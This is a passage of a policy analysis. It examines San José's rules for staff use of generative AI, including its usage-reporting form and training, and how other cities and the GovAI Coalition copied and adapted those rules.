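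This reasoning helps to explain the 2025 rule. Residents are most likely to recognise AI-generated text when it still sounds like ChatGPT, so the city has the most to gain by disclosing it before they notice. The city has a stronger reason to disclose unchecked translations and transcripts, because a resident who relies on a translated notice about a deadline needs to know that the date might be wrong, even if the warning makes the city look worse.

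### Reporting use to the city

Staff report their use through an online form, which the city says takes one minute. The 2023 form, shown in a Government Technology screenshot, asked what they had used AI for and how much time they thought it had saved, and requested a copy of the conversation. The city wanted to learn how staff used the tools and improve its advice. In the September 2023 version, the city assured staff that it would track use only in aggregate.

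The 2023 guidelines required staff to report every use of generative AI. At a minute per form, an employee who used ChatGPT twenty times a day would have spent twenty minutes a day reporting it, and probably few would have done so. In April 2025 the city began asking for only one report for each new kind of use and said that responses were anonymous.

The city did not make clear what counts as a new kind of use. It first asks staff to record "at least one instance" of their AI use, which someone who reads no further could take to mean one report ever. In a fuller section, it asks for a report whenever they use AI in a new way. It gives the example of grant applications, which an employee need not report each time, but then treats them as part of a broader category of "email drafting". An employee who has already reported using AI for emails can't tell whether a first grant application needs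 another report.

Anonymity should make employees more willing to admit to uses they are unsure about. But the city then can't use the form to check who has complied, or ask someone how an interesting use worked out. If the city still asks for a copy of the conversation, employees may not be very anonymous, since a chat about a particular project can easily reveal who wrote it.

### Early findings and working groups

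*How cities are embracing generative AI* (Wray, 2023) reported that within about two months the form had revealed three areas of interest: memos to the council, requests for proposals in procurement, and the classification and posting of jobs. The city set up monthly working groups in these areas, where staff shared experience and discussed risks. The IT department led the groups with specialists, such as the human resources department for job postings.

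The findings were plausible but not very surprising, since Government Technology reported that employees were already using AI for memos and job postings when the guidelines came out. The form was probably most useful in helping the city decide where to start. The working groups were also supposed to help write the city's AI policy and define "substantial portion". Later versions of the guidelines list one general working group, where city staff can discuss uses and raise concerns.

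### What staff learn in training

The opening session of the city's AI training course, which began on 16 April 2025, included little about reporting AI use. The slides summarize the guidelines as five rules: fact-check the output, stop the AI from training on conversations, treat generative AI like email because of public records law, cite images, video and audio, and expect extra rules from departments. These rules omit usage reporting and citing text, although another slide covers citing text that is almost word-for-word from the AI or "sounds like ChatGPT".

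The slides left out reporting, although both the old and the new version of the guidelines required it. The session took place eight days before the city issued the revised guidelines, which may explain some of the other differences but not this one. Another slide includes an instruction to turn on ChatGPT's temporary chat to switch off chat history. Staff who do this would have to save the conversation before closing it to have a copy for the form.

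The course gave the city another way to learn about AI use. Participants filled in a survey before they received a ChatGPT subscription and another at the end. To earn a certificate, they had to present an assistant they had built. According to the slides, four of these assistants each save staff between 200 and more than 1,000 hours a year. The largest saving is for an assistant that helped a transportation specialist win a $12 million grant. The slides don't explain how anyone measured the hours, and the people running a course have good reason to show its most successful examples.

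### What a count of reports could show

No public figures have turned up on how many reports staff have filed or how many staff comply. A count of reports would be a poor measure of how much staff use AI. Reporting is required, but it is voluntary in practice because nobody can easily tell who has skipped the form. Enthusiastic employees are probably more likely to fill it in, and those who have broken a rule are the least likely to. The reported time savings are also employees' own guesses.

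The count would also mean different things before and after April 2025. An employee who used ChatGPT for a hundred emails should have filed a hundred reports under the old rule but only one under the new one. Reports could therefore fall sharply after the change even if use rose a lot.

The form is better suited to finding out what staff use AI for than how many use it or how often. If one employee reported using AI to compare vendors' proposals, the city would know it needed to explain its rule on evaluations, no matter how many others had not reported their use. The city could better estimate the number of users and how often they use AI by surveying a random sample of staff and checking activity on its ChatGPT licences, though licence activity would not include use through personal accounts.

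## How other cities copied, adapted and cited the guidelines

Salt Lake City reused much of the text of San José's guidelines, Austin adopted their structure, and San Francisco named them as one source among several. A city may cite San José but take almost nothing from it, so counting mentions would overstate how far the guidelines spread.

### Salt Lake City's copy

The clearest copy is Salt Lake City's *Guide for Applying the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy*, written by the innovation team in the city's IT department. A note on the cover says the guide "closely models the structure and language" of San José's guidelines, with San José's permission. The guide is undated, but it includes the sections on copyright and ownership that San José added in September 2023, so the team worked from that version or a later one.

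Salt Lake City also turned much of the text into a formal policy, which the guide reprints and explains. The policy doesn't mention San José. When InnovateUS, which trains public employees, announced a partnership with Salt Lake City, it quoted the city's policies as recognising "the opportunity for a controlled and responsible approach", a phrase from San José's executive summary.

Salt Lake City kept all six principles under the same names and in the same order, including the advice to use AI "with a healthy dose of skepticism". It sorts information into mid-risk, high-risk and prohibited, with San José's examples for each level. It uses the same sample citation for a document drafted with ChatGPT, and the same giraffe in a suit and tie. Both cities require staff to cite AI when it produced "a substantial portion" of the final text, but neither defines that phrase.

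The main changes were these:

| Subject | San José, September 2023 | Salt Lake City |
|---|---|---|
| Records law | California's Public Records Act | Utah's Government Records Access and Management Act |
| Retention | In a later section | Also in the first rule on use |
| Accounts | Separate account under a city email address | The same, plus a ban on personal accounts for city business |
| AI-written code for live use | Prohibited | High-risk |
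| Evaluations, translation and audio | Prohibited | "Extremely high-risk" |
| Usage reporting | Online form | None |

Mentioning retention in the rule itself is an improvement, because employees who read only the rules now learn that they may have to keep a chat. But like San José's rule, the policy leaves them to work out which chats to keep and for how long, saying only that what users enter "is a record requiring retention considerations".

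Salt Lake City's ban on personal accounts is a smaller change than it seems, because San José already required a separate work account. Salt Lake City still warns employees that the public may be able to obtain work chats from their personal accounts. The warning is sensible because some employees will probably break the ban.

Salt Lake City also added sample citations that give the date and state whether staff edited the text. The date would help anyone requesting the original chat. San José, by contrast, removed the tool's name from its sample citations in 2025.

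Salt Lake City made one small change that weakens the rule on confidential information. San José warned that what users enter "may be viewable and usable by the company", but Salt Lake City replaced "the company" with "the City". This may be deliberate, since its IT department monitors the tools that employees use. But the change removes the best reason for the rule, that an outside company may use the data. That warning appears only in the policy's paragraph on who owns the content.

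Salt Lake City's new "extremely high-risk" level softened San José's bans to different degrees. For audio, "Do not generate" became "Use extreme caution". For evaluations, mostly the label changed, because a person must still make the evaluation. The change for translation is less clear. Salt Lake City copied San José's view that general AI models should pass an evaluation before the city uses them for translation, which implies that staff are not yet allowed to use them. But an employee who went by the label alone might think they were allowed, and would then need San José's advice to have a fluent speaker check translations, which Salt Lake City left out.

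The extra level also caused some confusion. The guide lists evaluating job applicants as extremely high-risk information, although it is a task. The overview says an appendix gives examples of prohibited uses, but the appendix contains none. Salt Lake City inherited other faults from San José. Its policy repeats the doubtful explanation, which San José left in place in 2025, that an AI system "will not keep the data you provide" once a user opts out of data collection. The guide more carefully says that conversations are deleted after a period, but deleting them still conflicts with the duty to retain records.

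Salt Lake City copied most of San José's rules but not the form San José used to learn how staff were applying them. Salt Lake City's guide and policy don't require staff to report their use of AI, though staff can email questions to the innovation team.

### Austin's risk levels

Austin approved its Generative AI Standards in autumn 2023, within months of San José's first release. The Austin Monitor, a local news site, reported that the city based them largely on San José's guidelines. Austin used the same three levels of risk for information and also kept personal data and confidential business information out of AI tools. Both cities called the lowest level "mid" instead of the usual "low", which suggests copying.

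Austin was stricter than San José in places. It put health data in the prohibited level and, according to the Austin Monitor, told staff to cite AI whenever they used it to create a city document, not just when they used it for a substantial portion. Austin also argued that prompts are open to public information requests because they become available for AI training. San José's July 2023 version contained much the same faulty argument.

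Austin's council asked for much broader rules in an April 2025 resolution. It wanted human review of every use of AI, and guidelines that ban social scoring and the use of AI alone to write police reports or make employment decisions. It also committed the city to consulting employees and their union before AI eliminates or significantly alters their jobs. San José's September 2023 guidelines don't require such consultation, as they cover how employees use AI rather than how AI might affect their employment.

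Austin's response so far consists mostly of plans. In December 2025, the city's chief information officer promised in *Staff Response to Artificial Intelligence Resolution 20250424-055* (Laake, 2025) to update the city's AI policy, set up a registry of its AI systems and add AI to its technology risk assessments. Laake also expected that complying with House Bill 149, a Texas law in force since January 2026, would fulfil most of the resolution.

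That seems optimistic. According to Laake's summary, the law requires government bodies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and bans practices such as social scoring. The summary includes no requirement for human review of every use or for consultation with a union. Laake did promise to notify unions, which is less than consulting them. The memo doesn't mention San José or the 2023 standards, so it is unclear whether the update will keep the three levels.

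The same risk label can mean different things in different cities. A full name and birth date are high-risk information in Austin's 2023 standards and in Salt Lake City, but they have been mid-risk in San José since April 2025. A consultant who works for more than one of these cities can't rely on the label.

### San Francisco's separate path

In November 2023, the *San Francisco Generative AI Guidelines* named San José as one of five sources, along with Boston, the United Kingdom, the White House science office and the California governor's office. San Francisco didn't say what it took from each. The city's three main rules were to check AI content, always disclose AI use and keep sensitive information out of public tools. These resemble San José's rules, but they are common advice and could have come from elsewhere.

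San Francisco's guidelines differed more from San José's in the details. They had no risk levels and no reporting form for individual employees. They allowed AI for repetitive coding tasks if engineers reviewed the results, while San José still banned AI-written code in live use. They were also stricter about disclosure, suggesting a note even for an email that ChatGPT had only revised.

By July 2025 San José and San Francisco had both licensed AI tools for staff and relaxed their rules on entering data into them. San Francisco's rules are easier to follow. San José describes its exception for city-issued tools in three different ways, while the *San Francisco Generative AI Guidelines* list the most sensitive class of data allowed in each tool, so employees who know a document's classification can look up where it may go. Staff may use data up to level 4 in Copilot Chat and Snowflake, but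 only up to level 3 in ChatGPT Enterprise. Health information also requires a special agreement with the supplier and the department's approval.

Both cities also reduced their disclosure requirements. San Francisco no longer requires disclosure for internal drafts. San José's rule is probably the same, despite the older examples left in its text. For public-facing or sensitive work, San Francisco staff must document AI use through the city's AI inventory process. When AI "substantially contributes" to a work product, they must also notify the people affected, name the tool and its version, confirm that staff reviewed the result and give a contact for corrections.

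San Francisco's test depends on how much the AI contributed, while San José's depends on whether the text still sounds like AI. A San Francisco employee therefore can't avoid disclosure just by rewording a draft. But San Francisco's "substantially" is about as vague as "substantial portion," the wording San José dropped. San Francisco's 2025 guidelines credit no other city, and the similarities may exist only because both cities had bought similar tools.

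### Later mentions in Berkeley and Brisbane

In January 2026 a Berkeley councilmember proposed that the city manager write AI guidelines for staff. The proposal, *Citywide Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence* (O'Keefe, 2026), listed San José, San Francisco, Long Beach and Santa Cruz County as places that already had guidelines. It took specific examples from the other three, such as Santa Cruz County's ban on using AI for hiring decisions, but mentioned San José again only in a fallback option. If the city manager decided against official guidelines, Berkeley could create risk tiers "based on San Jose's model". The proposal is not evidence that Berkeley adopted this structure.

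Brisbane, a small city just south of San Francisco, took more from San José than its acknowledgements show. Its AI policy, which Fernandez and Brown (2025) attached to the council report *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Workplan*, thanks ChatGPT 3.5 and six local governments, including San José. The opening of the policy's conclusion, about working "better, faster, and smarter" and the "fundamental rules" to remember, is almost word for word from San José's guidelines. Most of the glossary matches San Francisco's. Brisbane didn't adopt San José's risk levels or reporting form.

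### From requests for the text to the GovAI Coalition

Requests to reuse the guidelines helped lead San José to found the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that shares AI policies and templates. In *Cities Co-Creating the Future of AI* (2024), an interview by the Bay Area policy organisation SPUR, Gehami recalled that people from across the country suddenly contacted him, Tawfik and his colleague Leila Doty to ask if they could use the text. San José began talking to agencies including Austin, San Antonio, San Diego, Cleveland and the Colorado Department of Revenue. The agencies found they were looking at the same AI systems and asking many of the same questions.

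The GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition* page gives a different reason for forming the coalition. When San José asked companies how their products handled privacy and data, they were reluctant to answer. Staff in other agencies had the same problem, so San José proposed working together. The two accounts are compatible, because the requests put San José in touch with other agencies and the vendors' reluctance gave them a reason to organise, since companies would find it harder to ignore many customers than one.

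About 50 agencies attended the GovAI Coalition's first meeting in the first week of November 2023. The coalition published its first templates on 13 March 2024 and opened to companies, nonprofits and the public that month. Its resources now include an AI policy, a governance handbook, a vendor agreement and an incident response plan. These mostly help agencies buy and oversee AI systems of all kinds, whereas San José's guidelines cover how individual employees should use chatbots.

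In 2024 Gehami told SPUR that more than 100 agencies had adopted or were adopting the coalition's materials. Those materials were not copies of the guidelines, and some of the agencies had not finished adopting them. In August 2025 the GovAI Coalition (2025) listed writing AI policies from the templates among its members' achievements, but didn't say how many agencies had done so.

In autumn 2024 the GovAI Coalition had more than 800 members from over 300 local governments, ranging from Los Angeles to Nederland, Colorado, a town of 1,500. By April 2026 it had more than 3,000 members across over 900 agencies in several countries, according to Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit*. The number of agencies probably didn't triple, because the earlier figure includes only local governments and the later one includes government agencies of every kind.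 Joining doesn't commit an agency to using any of the templates.

San José is now giving up formal control of the coalition. On 7 April 2026 its council voted unanimously to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit, which the city expected to take about nine months. Tawfik told the council that being a city initiative made it harder for the coalition to grow and raise money. Macasero reported in *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role* that a $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation pays for the change. No city, including San José, will have a reserved seat on the new board.

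### What copying shows

The copying shows that other cities found the guidelines useful and wanted to avoid drafting their own from scratch. Salt Lake City could start with a finished document that included definitions, examples and a sample citation. It mainly needed to change the references to records law and adjust the rules it disagreed with. A small city without AI specialists might have no rules at all if it had to write them itself.

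Austin adopted San José's structure within months, before anyone could have known whether the guidelines kept confidential data out of chatbots or made residents trust the city more. Its adoption therefore doesn't show that the rules work. Tawfik told Government Technology in 2023 that the guidelines would "help us start the conversation", so other cities were copying a text that San José considered provisional.

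San José later reversed several of the rules that others had copied. It lifted the ban on AI translation and dropped the "substantial portion" test in April 2025, but version 5.1 of Salt Lake City's guide still includes the test and the old doubts about translation. A city that copies another's guidelines has to keep checking them for changes, or it may keep rules that the other city has dropped.

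Even with a policy, staff may not know what they're allowed to do. Brisbane gave employees its first AI policy in 2023. When it surveyed them in summer 2025, nearly 60% of the 46 who answered were using AI tools. Fernandez and Brown reported that most respondents wanted more support, such as basic training, clear direction from the city and help identifying which tools were safe and approved.
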